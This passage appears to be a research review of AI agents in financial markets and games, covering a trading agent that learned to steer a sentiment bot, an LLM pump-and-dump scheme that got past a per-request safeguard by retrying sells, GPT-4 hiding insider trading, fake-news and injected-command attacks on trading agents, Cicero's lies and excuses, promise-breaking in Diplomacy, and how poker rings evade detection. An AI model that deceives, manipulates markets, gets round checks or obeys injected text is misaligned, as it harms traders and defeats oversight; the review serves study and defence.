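One trader is a learning agent that acts about every 30 seconds by choosing two numbers. The first is how many shares to buy or sell. The second, from −1 to 1, sets the mood of a social media post. The software converts this number into a phrase such as "extremely negative" and prompts a small language model to write the post in that mood. The other trader is a rule-based bot. About once a minute, it samples posts, uses a second language model to classify them as positive, neutral or negative, and trades in the direction of the prevailing mood.

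Nobody told the learning agent to manipulate. Its reward was the percentage change in its portfolio's value, and it had no information about what its second number did.

The agent's profit averaged about $533 a day across the nine securities when it couldn't post and about $803, or 50% more, when it could. Profit rose for seven of the nine securities, and the bot's losses grew by 14%. Byrd concludes that the agent learned to steer the bot through its posts.

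That is plausible but not certain, because the bot lost only about $2.50 a day more, while the agent gained $270 more. Perhaps the bot's trades moved prices in the agent's favour, and most of the loss fell on the replayed orders, which can't adapt. The difference may also be partly due to luck, since each condition had only 180 trials and the standard deviation of daily profit was over $1,300 for most of the securities. Byrd also tested the agent on the same hour of trading that it had trained on. A more convincing test would be to check whether the agent tended to post cheerful messages just before selling.

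The language model that wrote the posts had no stake in the trades, and the agent that profited couldn't read. Anyone who examined only one of them would find no plan to mislead. The agent chose only the mood of the posts, but the language model added false details of its own. One post accused traders of a pump-and-dump and falsely reported that they had sold 10,000 shares within minutes.

Byrd presented *The Accidental Pump and Dump* (2025), on the same question, at a finance conference in Singapore in November 2025. "Accidental" fairly describes the agent's part, but Byrd had connected the agent's second number to the feed of a bot that treated every post as true and never learned from its losses. A bot that did learn from them might start to ignore the posts.

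### A scheme made of separate requests

Byrd's experiment had one misleading agent. *Your Agent Says Yes* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) spread a pump-and-dump scheme across several LLM agents and tested whether a common safeguard would stop it.

Their virtual exchange had ten agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, which could trade, send messages and launch their own crypto tokens. In half of the runs, another language model checked each financial request before it went through, but did not check messages. This model could allow the request, flag it as suspicious but let it pass, or block it. It had access to the requesting agent's notes and a few of that agent's recent messages, but not to what other agents had written.

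These agents did not come up with the scheme. The prompts told a wealthy trader, GoldenWhale, to launch a token, recruit a promoter, attract small investors and plan an exit, and even suggested MOON as a name. The experiment is therefore about the safeguard. In the run that Li and colleagues describe most fully, it went like this:

| Round | What the agents did | The check's verdict |
|---|---|---|
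| 1 | GoldenWhale creates MOON, keeps 35 million tokens and privately asks the promoter, CryptoGuru, for help | Flag |
| 2 | CryptoGuru buys MOON, publicly predicts a three- to fivefold rise and privately plans its exit | Flag |
| 2 | HappyTrader, a small investor, buys 1.8 million tokens, citing CryptoGuru | Allow |
| 3 | GoldenWhale and CryptoGuru try to sell, and claim to have done so | Block |
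| 3 | HappyTrader sells half of its tokens | Flag |
| 49–52 | GoldenWhale tries to sell four more times | Block |
| 53 | GoldenWhale tries again, and its MOON balance drops to zero | Flag |

Most of these requests to launch, buy or sell tokens look ordinary on their own. The pattern appears only when someone compares the trades with the private messages, which the check never did. The check also evaluated each attempt to sell without considering earlier attempts, so GoldenWhale could keep asking until one got through.

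In the four runs with the check switched on, it labelled 2,878 of 5,435 requests as misconduct but blocked only 503. It blocked 46% of the requests it labelled as pump-and-dump, 11% of those labelled as coordinated manipulation, 4% of those labelled as wash trading, and none of the 41 labelled as spoofing. These figures don't measure the check's accuracy, because the same model produced both the label and the verdict.

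The check may still have limited GoldenWhale's gains. In a rising market, its account grew by 5% and 9% in the two runs with the check and by 28% and 65% in the two without. Because there were so few runs, Li and colleagues don't claim the check caused the difference.

It isn't clear that the scheme hurt anybody either. HappyTrader's cash fell by about $4,000 in the round when it bought and rose by about $4,100 when it sold half, so it seems to have recovered its money by round 3. Li and colleagues claim a pump-and-dump pattern but don't claim that a victim lost money.

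### Breaking rules under pressure

Older evidence comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. In its 2023 experiment, GPT-4 traded on an insider tip and usually hid it, though nobody had told it to. Insider trading isn't manipulation in the sense used here, because the trader exploits a secret rather than misleading others about the price. But the case is relevant because the researchers only put the model under pressure to perform and left it free to misbehave. Ren and colleagues report that even the strongest instruction against illegal trading did not quite reduce the rate of it to zero.

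Later work suggests that the gap between words and actions persisted after GPT-4. Ren and colleagues describe ReguSim, a simulation that records what an agent says separately from the orders it tries to place. Agents that cited the rules and sounded compliant did not necessarily place compliant orders. In one test from Alpha Arena, a contest in which newer models traded real money, a model's visible reasoning differed from its internal reasoning. Neither result shows whether a current model would act on an insider tip as readily as GPT-4 did.

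Checks outside the model look more dependable than instructions in its prompt. In another study that Ren and colleagues cover, researchers tried 36 times to get an agent to take unauthorized actions. An agent without safeguards accepted all 36, and one with rules in its prompt accepted 20. When the model could only propose trades and a separate program checked identity, mandate and approvals, none of the attempts succeeded. Such checks protect a firm from trades it never authorized, but they would do less to stop GoldenWhale, which was selling its own tokens.

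### Agents as victims

Manipulators can also target LLM agents, and false news is an obvious way to do it. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported explosions at the White House. The S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes. Wang and Saxena (2026) recall this incident in *Fake News, Real Crashes*. They wanted to know how easily someone with only an ordinary social media account could mislead an LLM agent.

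The researchers mainly targeted a simple trading agent running on GPT-4o-mini, which read market data and news about 15 American stocks and decided whether to buy, sell or hold. They wrote 62 short pieces of false information, without first testing them on the agent, and inserted them into its news. An attack counted as a success if it changed the agent's action or the number of shares.

| Attack or defence | Share of decisions changed |
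|---|---|
| Text telling the agent to ignore its instructions | 14% |
| False information, on average | 62% |
| The two most effective items, about 30 words each | 100% |
| Effective item without its named source or its "BREAKING" tag | 0% |
| False facts, with the larger GPT-4o | 93% |
| Several agents that debate the decision | 74% |
| Several agents that report to one decision-maker | 9% |

The agent's task helps explain the first two rows. Its instructions tell it to act on news, so an order to forget them conflicts with its task, whereas a report of a chief executive's arrest is the kind of news it is meant to act on. An agent that ignored such reports would miss the real ones. Wang and Saxena argue that no defence can tell a well-made fake from genuine breaking news from the text alone, and that it has to check the source or compare the report with the market.

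The agent's behavior in the fourth row is harder to excuse. It couldn't verify the claim with or without the named source, yet adding the source to the same claim changed whether it traded. Byrd's language model had found one of these cues without guidance. A sample post from that experiment opens with "BREAKING: Apple (AAPL) is on the RISE!"

Whether the manipulation worked also depended on what the agent was about to do. A fake panel of market indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent was about to hold but only 12% when it was about to buy. GPT-5, a stronger reasoning model, was no better than GPT-4o at resisting false facts. One safety-tuned model seemed immune when the false item carried a label that gave it away, but it changed 46% of its decisions when the same item appeared unlabeled among real news.

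Other attacks have had smaller or less direct effects. Ren and colleagues summarize several:

- Researchers altered a single day's headlines with hidden text and with letters from other alphabets that look the same to a person. The trading system's annual return fell by 3.7 percentage points on average, and by 17.7 in the worst case.
- AutoRedTrader invents financial news and refines it by watching how the agent reacts. Of its fake items, 69% reached the agent's decision and 27% changed the trade.
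- In Fin-Bias, models largely copied whatever analyst rating appeared in a report, even when the rating was fake.
- TradeTrap tampered with an agent's records of its own holdings, among other things. Small changes led to extreme bets and heavy losses.

The 27% isn't directly comparable with Wang and Saxena's 62%, because AutoRedTrader attacked a different agent, which traded Bitcoin. The attacks also require different levels of access. Anyone can post a rumour, but changing an agent's records means getting inside the firm's systems.

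A false post has to move the price before its author can profit, and misleading one agent won't move it. In Wang and Saxena's experiment, a successful attack led the agent to commit about $16,000 of its $20,000. A thousand such agents reacting at once would place $16 million of orders. That is small compared with a day's trading in Apple, but it could easily move the price of a thinly traded stock. The danger therefore depends on how many agents read the same feed and how similarly they respond to it.

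## Evidence from multi-player games

Investigators seldom know what an agent in a market was planning when it sent a misleading message or order. Games leave a better record because the rules stay the same, the server logs every move, and the score shows who gained. In Diplomacy, a board game set in Europe before the First World War, seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their orders all at once, so researchers can compare a promise with the move that followed.

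Games with three or more players are the most relevant to collusion, because two players can gain at a third's expense. In chess or Go, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the two can't both benefit from a deal. Suppose instead that three players each put $10 in a pot and secretly name one of the others. If two name each other, they split the $30 and gain $5 each, and the third loses $10. The rules don't determine which pair will form, and a player who expects to be left out can try to split the other two by offering one of them more than half.

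### From scripts to Pluribus

Most bots in online games follow scripts. A resource-gathering bot walks a set route, mines ore, sells it and starts again. Early poker bots followed hand-written rules, such as "raise with a pair of tens or better". Scripts did badly at games that depend on other people. According to *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, rule-based Diplomacy programs played far worse than humans, and a neural network that learned by imitating human games then beat the best earlier programs by a wide margin.

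Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, learned by playing against copies of itself. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes its training, which used counterfactual regret minimization. After each simulated hand, the program reviews one player's decisions and calculates what the other actions would have earned. If folding lost $10 and calling would have won $30, the regret for calling rises by $40. The program then becomes more likely to choose actions with more regret. This resembles the method used by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes's pricing programs, which came close to competitive pricing when they updated every price at once. Training took eight days on one server and cost about $144 at cloud prices.

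In a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a Nash equilibrium strategy can't lose on average, whatever the opponent does. That guarantee disappears with a third player. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with players who each choose a spot on a ring and want to be as far as possible from everyone else. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many, so players who each aim for a different one can end up bunched together. They therefore judged Pluribus by whether it beat strong players.

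In the first experiment, one copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, from a pool of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. After a correction for luck, Pluribus won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25 thousandths. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand, so if it is $100, Pluribus won $4.80 a hand. The result is fairly good evidence that Pluribus made a profit, but the standard error is too large to give a good estimate of how much.

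In the second experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. Brown and Sandholm say that the copies could not intentionally collude against the human player, because Pluribus doesn't adapt to its opponents and had no information about who they were. Pluribus beat the two players by an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15 thousandths.

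This design rules out a pact between the copies, but they could still have gained from playing alongside one another. Pluribus had trained only against itself, so a table with five copies and one human was close to the one its strategy was built for. The first experiment suggests that Pluribus didn't need this advantage to win, since a single copy with no partners also won. But an owner could easily turn the copies into a colluding team by letting them share their cards, without any more poker training. Brown and Sandholm withheld their code because people play poker for money.

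### Did Cicero deceive its partners?

Diplomacy players need allies to do well, whereas poker offers few chances to cooperate. Meta's Cicero learned to find allies by writing messages to other players. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, entered it in 40 games of an online league without telling its 82 opponents that it was an AI. Its average score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for the others, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

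A planning module predicted what every player would do and chose Cicero's moves for the turn. A language model then wrote messages to fit those moves. Filters removed messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan, or would weaken Cicero's position, for instance by warning a player of an attack. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that this made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners".

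Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, went through the game transcripts and disagreed. (This is the philosopher Simon Goldstein, not the Goldstein of the trading studies.) In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea against England. It then told England that it would help defend the North Sea, and reported back to Germany that England believed it. In another game, Cicero attacked a player with whom it had a non-aggression agreement. After a ten-minute outage, it claimed to have been on the phone with a girlfriend. SpaceDaily reported that Meta did not contest the findings and called Cicero "purely a research project".

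Park and colleagues argue that the North Sea case can't be a change of mind, because the deal with Germany came first. However, Cicero evaluated messages only in terms of the current turn's moves, without modeling their effect on later relationships, so no part of it could have planned a long deception. Its design could produce the same result in other ways. It revised its plan after every message, so a promise could be true when sent but false ten minutes later. Its statements about future turns also came from a model that imitated people, who break promises in Diplomacy.

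The filter against harmful messages also had a side effect, which Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, describes in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). When Cicero was about to attack someone, every honest message would have revealed the attack, so the filter rejected them all and Cicero went silent. If it was still trying to cooperate with a player it had annoyed, it would often open the next round with an excuse such as "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time". Zijlstra supposes that it learned this from people, who say such things after a silence. Players often accepted the excuse if they hadn't heard it before.

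These examples do not show how often Cicero misled people. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports on 24 new games in which two to four people played with copies of Cicero, knowing that a bot was in the game. A program compared the moves players promised with the moves they made. It flagged a broken commitment in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people and in 1.5% of people's messages to each other. However, about half of its flags were wrong, and it could not detect a false offer of alliance or a strategic silence.

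The players suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, twice the rate for messages from other people. But their suspicions were unreliable. They marked 162 messages from other people as lies, and only five of those were among the 45 that the senders had admitted were lies.

It's unclear whether deception won Cicero many games. In 180 games among copies of Cicero, the best form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres (the territories that count as points), while playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. Copies may be harder to fool than people, though. The description "largely honest" seems to fit what Cicero wrote about its next move, but not how it treated its partners.

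### LLM agents that punish, lie and betray

Cicero needed special training, whereas general-purpose LLM agents can play from a prompt. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023, final version 2025), Elif Akata and co-authors had models play simple two-player games over ten rounds against each other, hand-coded strategies and people. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both do better if they cooperate, GPT-4 responded to a single defection by the other player by defecting for the rest of the game, a strategy called grim trigger. It did worse in a game where the fair solution is to take turns, because it kept choosing its own favourite option. It did better when asked to predict the other player's move before choosing its own.

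A cartel needs both skills, since its members have to punish cheats and share the gains. However, GPT-4 is an old model, and some newer models in lechmazur's auctions needed no help to propose taking turns.

Dharna and colleagues recount that agents trained independently on the repeated prisoner's dilemma kept defecting. Agents using LOLA, a method that accounts for how each move will change what the opponent learns, learned tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates first and defects only after the other player does.

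In social-deduction games, some players must hide a secret role. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 text-only games of Among Us, in which impostors try to kill the crew without being caught, and the crew try to finish their tasks or vote the impostors out. Each game had four to eight agents, all using Llama 3.2. Another model, Gemini, classified 91.2% of the agents' deceptive statements as equivocation, meaning vague or evasive talk, and 2.2% as outright falsehoods. No type of deception predicted who won.

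This suggests that the agents avoided direct lies, but part of the vagueness may be how a small model talks. Equivocation was also the main category in the crew's statements, even though they had no secret role to hide. Gemini classed 0.7% of statements as concealment, which is probably too low because omissions are hard to spot in a transcript.

Kao and Vats (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, compared LLM agents with people in Mafia, a game in which a hidden minority tries to avoid being voted out. They ran 35 games with GPT-4o agents, then gave an automated detector the transcripts of those games and of 28 human games. The detector was worse at identifying the mafia in the LLM games. The agents may have been better liars than the people, or the innocent agents may have sounded so much like the mafia that the detector had fewer cues to use.

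*Lies We Can See* (2026) moves Among Us into a three-dimensional world to study how agents can mislead through what they do as well as what they write.

In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) measured betrayal more directly. They had four models each play France in eight games, mainly against small models, and used GPT-4o to identify France's promises and check them against its next orders. The average share of promises broken ranged from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51% for Kimi-K2. The table shows the share broken for each type of promise.

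| Model | Not to attack | To stay out of the way | To attack together | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |
| Mistral-Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |

Duffy and colleagues interpret this as strategic behavior, in which the models kept promises that required little of them and broke those that limited their options. Incompetence would produce much the same pattern. A model can keep a promise to stay away by doing nothing, but to support a unit it must write a valid order, and the game rejected 6 to 14% of the orders that models submitted. Support orders were often invalid, and the judges counted a failure to act as a broken promise. The first two columns are therefore better evidence of betrayal than the last two.

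In a separate test, the researchers told a model playing Turkey to win over six hostile powers, all run by Mistral-Small. Lying improved a power's attitude toward Turkey in 11% of cases. The most effective trick was a fake administrator's command ordering the reader to obey, which worked in 31% of cases but would hardly work on a person.

### Poker rings and farming bots

On commercial platforms, bots play for money. A poker ring is a group of accounts under common control, and its simplest advantage is that the accounts can see each other's cards. Suppose an account has four hearts after the first three community cards and needs a fifth. It has seen five cards, and 9 of the other 47 are hearts, so the next card will be a heart 19.1% of the time. The pot is $80 and a call costs $20. Leaving aside later bets, calling is profitable only if the chance of a heart is above 20%, so an honest player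 folds.

Suppose three partners have folded and revealed their six cards to the account. If none of the six is a heart, the chance that the next card is a heart is 9 in 41, or 22%, and the account should call. If three are hearts, the chance is 6 in 41, or about 15%, and it should fold. Either choice looks reasonable to the other players.

Partners can also raise in turn to drive out a player caught between them, or avoid betting against each other. Some rings keep their accounts at separate tables, where they have more strangers to win from. Winning from a partner earns the owner nothing and loses the fee the site takes from the pot. Accounts at the same table can pass money to each other by losing on purpose, which players call chip dumping.

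In 2015, players of Omaha, a relative of hold'em, compared their hand records on PokerStars and reported a group of accounts with nearly identical playing statistics. They estimated the group's winnings at about $1.5 million. The low cost of running a program like Pluribus helps explain why such rings appeal to their owners. Pluribus was trained with about $150 of computing and played on two ordinary server processors.

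Farming bots harm honest players by changing prices in the game's economy. They gather materials around the clock, which lowers the price that honest gatherers get, and they collect coins, which raises the price of scarce goods. One well-known bot, Glider, played the early levels of *World of Warcraft* for its users. According to an American appeals court in *MDY Industries v. Blizzard* (2010), Glider's maker had sold 120,000 licences by 2008. Blizzard, the game's publisher, counted 465,000 complaints about bots in a little over three years. It introduced software called Warden to detect unauthorized programs and banned most Glider users. Glider's maker then changed the program to evade Warden.

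### How operators find them

Besides scanning a player's computer, operators can look for patterns in play, some of which are easier for a bot to disguise than others.

| Signal | What the operator looks for | Effect of varying the play |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Identical delays, or sessions without breaks | Random pauses hide most of it |
| Input | Clicks on the same pixel, straight mouse paths | Imitating human movement hides much of it |
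| Similarity | Accounts with the same habits over thousands of hands | Small random changes average out |
| Seating | Accounts that are often online together but never share a table | None, unless the accounts sometimes meet |
| Chip transfers | Repeated, one-sided losses to the same account | Spreading them out delays detection |
| Shared cards | Decisions that depend on a partner's hidden cards | Hiding it completely means giving up the advantage |

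Accounts that share a strategy look similar over many hands because random variation averages out. If an account plays a quarter of the hands it is dealt, its measured rate over 10,000 hands will usually fall within one percentage point of 25%. Human players differ from one another by much more than that, so ten accounts that agree to within a point on this and several other habits probably share a strategy. An agent that randomizes its actions from hand to hand, as Pluribus does, still has stable averages. Copies of an agent would need different averages to look different, and some of those averages will be less profitable. An owner could instead run each account on a different model, which would weaken this signal considerably.

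Seating records can be equally useful evidence. If two accounts play 200 sessions at the same hours and have a one in ten chance of sharing a table each time, the probability that they never meet is 0.9²⁰⁰, or less than one in a billion. Such a record is a reason to investigate but not proof, because two friends who agree to avoid each other would leave the same record.

The test for shared cards is the hardest to evade, because the operator can see every hand. The operator can sort an account's close decisions by what a suspected partner held at the time. Honest players' choices can't depend on cards they never saw, but a card-sharer who needs a heart to complete a flush calls more often when the partner holds no hearts. A ring can blur this difference by sometimes calling or folding at random, but it can remove the difference only by no longer using the shared information.

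Players can also help detect AI agents. Cicero's opponents in the 2022 league sent no in-game messages suggesting they had spotted a bot. When Wongkamjan and colleagues told players that a bot was present, the players identified it fairly well by the end of a game, and better if they had met it before. Newer models may be harder to tell apart from people.

### What carries over to markets

The rates of lying in these games don't carry over to markets. Diplomacy and Among Us permit lies, and an impostor in Among Us who admits to being one loses. A model that deceives in these games may be doing what the prompt asked for, whereas spoofing in a market is illegal. Apollo Research's insider-trading experiment is better evidence of how models behave in markets than these games are.

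Betrayal rates in Diplomacy are also a poor guide to how long a cartel would last. Only one player can win outright, so allies have a reason to turn on each other before the end, whereas two sellers can both profit from high prices for years. Their customers are in the position of the third player in the pot game, except that they usually can't make one of the sellers a better offer.

The ways agents misled or signalled to others are more likely to carry over to markets. Cicero's silences show that checking an agent's messages for false statements isn't enough, and a trading agent with such a filter could behave the same way. Agents can also signal without messages. Diplodocus, another Meta program, played a version of Diplomacy that forbids talking. Zijlstra recalls that it moved into Zijlstra's home territory, then repeatedly supported Zijlstra's units when doing so had no tactical purpose.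 Zijlstra took this as an offer to cooperate, left an opening, and was attacked at once. Trading orders could carry signals in the same way.

The precaution in the Pluribus experiment, where copies of Pluribus could neither identify each other nor adapt to what the others did, carries over only partly to financial exchanges. Most exchanges hide traders' identities, but anonymity didn't stop the speculators in Dou and colleagues' study from colluding, because they could react to the last price. Exchanges also can't use the poker operator's best test, because they see traders' orders but not the information each trader had when placing them.

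## Evidence from deployed systems

Most financial firms in a recent British survey use AI agents, but few let them trade, so there is far less evidence from real markets than from experiments. The best field study is about German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017.

### How much firms let agents do

The most detailed figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full survey, which included the questions about agents. The percentages below are from DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), and the last column converts them into numbers of firms.

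| What the firm uses agents for | Share of firms | Firms, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting decisions that people make | 80% | 84 |
| Acting within preset rules | 46% | 48 |
| Acting alone, except where a person must approve | 22% | 23 |
| Starting and completing actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% | 2 |
| Executing trades, including plans for the coming year | At most 9% | 9 or fewer |

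A firm can appear in several rows. The most common agents help with office work and coding.

These figures count firms rather than trades. If one of the two firms in the fourth row were a big trading house, its agents could send more orders than all the other firms' agents combined. The questions were also about AI agents, which presumably excludes older trading programs that have sent orders without human approval for decades. The survey is therefore evidence that few firms let an AI agent choose trades, but not that people approve most trades.

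Other surveys give very different numbers, largely because they define autonomy differently. CIO Dive cites a report by the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave them autonomy. This means 58% of all the firms gave agents autonomy, compared with 2% in the British survey. But if acting within preset rules counts as autonomy, the British figure is at least 46%. Burges Salmon's *an eye on ai in financial services* summarizes a global survey in which about 21% of firms had taken agents beyond the pilot stage.

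Trading firms have been cautious about autonomous AI. They use more autonomous forms of it mainly for research, coding support, surveillance and other low-risk tasks, according to the Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report*. In November 2026 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee still considered that agents had only limited use in systemically important functions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网).

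*Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that traders expect to keep their jobs for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Traders have an obvious interest in believing this, but their view fits what firms told the Bank about the coming year.

One reason for the caution is that a firm can't easily tell whether an agent trades well. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that agents do well at programming because a computer can check the output and errors surface quickly. They do worst where nobody can check their work immediately. A trading agent's results arrive quickly, but daily results mostly reflect luck. If an agent earns an average of 0.05% a day, or roughly 13% a year, with a daily standard deviation of 1%, it takes 1,600 trading days,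 or more than six years, for its average return to reach twice the standard error. The vendor will probably have replaced the model long before then.

This caution may not last. The Bank's July report suggests that firms may rely on AI more directly in trading if it starts to outperform older models in tests. In November the FCA said that financial firms were moving from experimenting with agents to deploying them (Albu, 2026, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*).

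Firms also depend heavily on outside suppliers, which could make their agents behave alike. Third parties provided 53% of the AI systems that firms in the British survey considered most important, up from 35% two years earlier. Three companies accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. Two firms can rent computers from the same company and run different models, so sharing a supplier doesn't mean their agents are copies. According to 凤凰网, only 24% of firms said they understood their third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on suppliers' assurances. Many would therefore struggle to explain why their system had acted like a competitor's.

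### Agents that trade real money in public

Some LLM agents trade real money by themselves in public contests. In October and November 2025, Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency futures in the first season of its Alpha Arena contest. Two made a profit and four lost money, including GPT-5, which lost more than half of its stake. Those models are now out of date, and luck could explain much of the ranking, because each model had one account and traded for a little over two weeks.

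Contests like this are a poor test of whether agents would manipulate a market. The six accounts held $60,000 in total, while traders exchange billions of dollars' worth of Bitcoin futures a day. Even with borrowed money, an agent trading one of these accounts could hardly move the price, so it had little to gain from trying to manipulate it.

An agent would have more influence over an obscure crypto token or a small prediction market, where a few thousand dollars can move the price. Public blockchains record the account behind every trade, which gives researchers more data than an anonymous stock exchange would. But researchers still need to know which accounts belong to agents and what the owners told those agents to do.

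### Petrol prices in Germany

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that pricing software can weaken competition in a real market. German law makes petrol stations' prices public, so software can track every local rival's prices, and economists can study the same data.

The data don't show which stations bought software, so the researchers inferred it. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) summarizes their method. The researchers tracked how often each station changed its price in a day, how quickly it responded to rivals, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each of these four markers, they found the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply. They classed a station as an adopter if at least two of these changes came within four weeks of each other.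 About 20% of stations qualified. Most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, around the time that suppliers were advertising the software.

This method will misclassify some stations. A new manager might reprice more often and watch rivals more closely without any software, and a station might buy software but use it cautiously. The choice of markers also affects which stations count as adopters. In a January 2021 draft, Assad and colleagues used three markers instead of four and classed about 30% of stations as adopters. They still found that margins rose only at stations with local competition.

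The researchers also had to rule out other reasons for higher margins. If a new housing estate brings more drivers to a station and its owner responds by buying software, margins might have risen even without the software. They therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as an instrumental variable to predict whether each of its stations would adopt it. When a brand subsidizes the software, many of its stations adopt at once for reasons that have little to do with conditions at any one of them.

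The method works only if the brand's decision affects a station's margin solely through the software. If head office introduced a new pricing policy at the same time, the estimated effect of the software would also include the effect of that policy. The findings depend heavily on this assumption because, according to *Algorithmic collusion: A critical review* (2021), the effects in the 2020 version were significant only when the researchers used the instrumental variable. The effects could still be real, because a simple comparison would miss them if struggling stations were the most eager to adopt the software.

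In the version accepted for publication, adoption raised margins by about 15% on average. Stations with no local competitor gained nothing. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and were then almost 40% higher than in markets where none had. The 2020 version showed a similar pattern but estimated smaller increases of 9% on average and 28% where both stations in a two-station market adopted.

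Retaliation could explain why every station had to adopt the software. Suppose a station earns an extra €200 a day by undercutting its rival. It keeps the full €200 if the rival takes a day to respond, but only about €2 if the rival's software responds within 15 minutes. If only one station has the software, its rival has little reason to undercut it. The station with the software can still profit by undercutting its slower rival, so both are deterred only when both have it.

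The stations' behaviour offers some support for this. After every station in a market had adopted the software, each became more likely to cut its price immediately after a rival did, but no more likely to respond to a price rise. Faster software alone should have sped up both responses. Clark and Ershov call the pattern only "somewhat analogous" to a punishment strategy or to price matching. The evidence they describe doesn't show whether stations cut prices further than was best for their short-run profit, which would be a better sign of enforcement.

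Several other explanations are possible:

- **Better pricing.** The software may be good at spotting when drivers will pay more. But a station with no competition should benefit from that too, and those stations gained nothing.
- **Fast rules without punishment.** In Brown and MacKay's model, one shop with faster software is enough to raise both shops' prices. That doesn't fit the German markets where only one station adopted. Their other case, in which both shops have fast software and follow simple rules, fits better.
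- **Learning errors.** Two programs can hold prices up because their mistakes reinforce each other, as in Banchio and Mantegazza's simulations. This also requires both stations to use learning software.
- **A shared supplier.** Many German stations adopted software from one company, a2i Systems, as Harrington (2024) notes. A supplier with several clients in one town might design rules that discourage undercutting, or use one client's data to set another's prices.

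The price data alone can't distinguish between the last three. Clark and Ershov suggest that competition authorities take a census of petrol-pricing software, which would show whether local rivals use the same product. They say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the software companies or petrol brands.

It isn't clear whether the stations use learning agents like those in the simulations. Suppliers advertise artificial intelligence and machine learning but reveal little about their algorithms. They say that most customers let the software run without human intervention, so it may be considerably more autonomous than most agents in British finance.

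American tenants and hotel guests have made similar complaints about shared software. By 2023, plaintiffs had filed more than 20 lawsuits against RealPage, which sells pricing software to landlords, claiming that the software let landlords coordinate on higher rents. The lawsuits allege that the company coordinated its clients, so even a proven case would not show that independent agents had learned to collude.

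### Bots that did what they were told

In the best-known prosecutions for manipulation by bots, people had designed the scheme.

Michael Coscia, an American commodities trader, commissioned two programs in 2011. They placed small orders that he wanted to fill on one side of the market, and large orders on the other side to move the price. According to the appeals court in *United States v. Coscia* (2017), the programmer testified that the software cancelled the large orders if a set time passed (usually milliseconds), if another trader filled part of them, or if the small orders traded completely. The second condition in particular suggests that Coscia did not want the large orders to trade, since a trader who did would have no reason to cancel one just because somebody had started to fill it. Coscia received a three-year prison sentence.

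Companies have also used bots to do wash trading for hire. In October 2024, federal prosecutors in Boston announced charges against 18 people and companies for manipulating crypto markets. Prosecutors said that some of the companies, which called themselves market makers, used bots to trade tokens back and forth and sold this fake volume to the tokens' promoters. The FBI had arranged for its own token, NexFundAI, to be created as part of the investigation. Two of the companies, Gotbit and CLS Global, pleaded guilty in 2025.

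These bots were fast and needed no approval for each order, but people decided to use them to mislead other traders. Coscia had his program place the decoy orders, and the token promoters paid for the fake trading volume.

Neither the prosecutions nor the petrol study confirms that an agent manipulated a market or colluded without being asked to. To confirm such a case, an investigator would need to know what the agent did, what its owner had asked for, and how the agent arrived at its strategy. The petrol study used price data without access to the software. In the prosecutions, evidence of the owners' plans showed that they had planned the manipulation.

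These cases are also weak evidence of how often agents manipulate markets without being told to. Prosecutors can build a case much more easily when a programmer testifies about the instructions or an undercover agent buys the service. Byrd's simulated trader, which learned to spoof from its profits alone, would have left neither kind of evidence. Goldstein adds that researchers have no data on which market participants use which algorithms. A learning agent could therefore have manipulated a real market undetected, but this possibility is not evidence that one has.

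### Do laboratory results carry over?

There is little field evidence, so it matters how far the experiments apply to real markets. Goldstein trusts them because a program cannot distinguish a laboratory market from a real one.

A Q-learning program can't tell a test from real use, but a test that doesn't reproduce the relevant real conditions would still be useless.

Simulated markets leave out many features of real ones. Some, such as the arrival of new competitors, would probably reduce collusion. Others might help agents collude. For example, a real firm can buy the same software as its rival or train its agent on years of the rival's prices.

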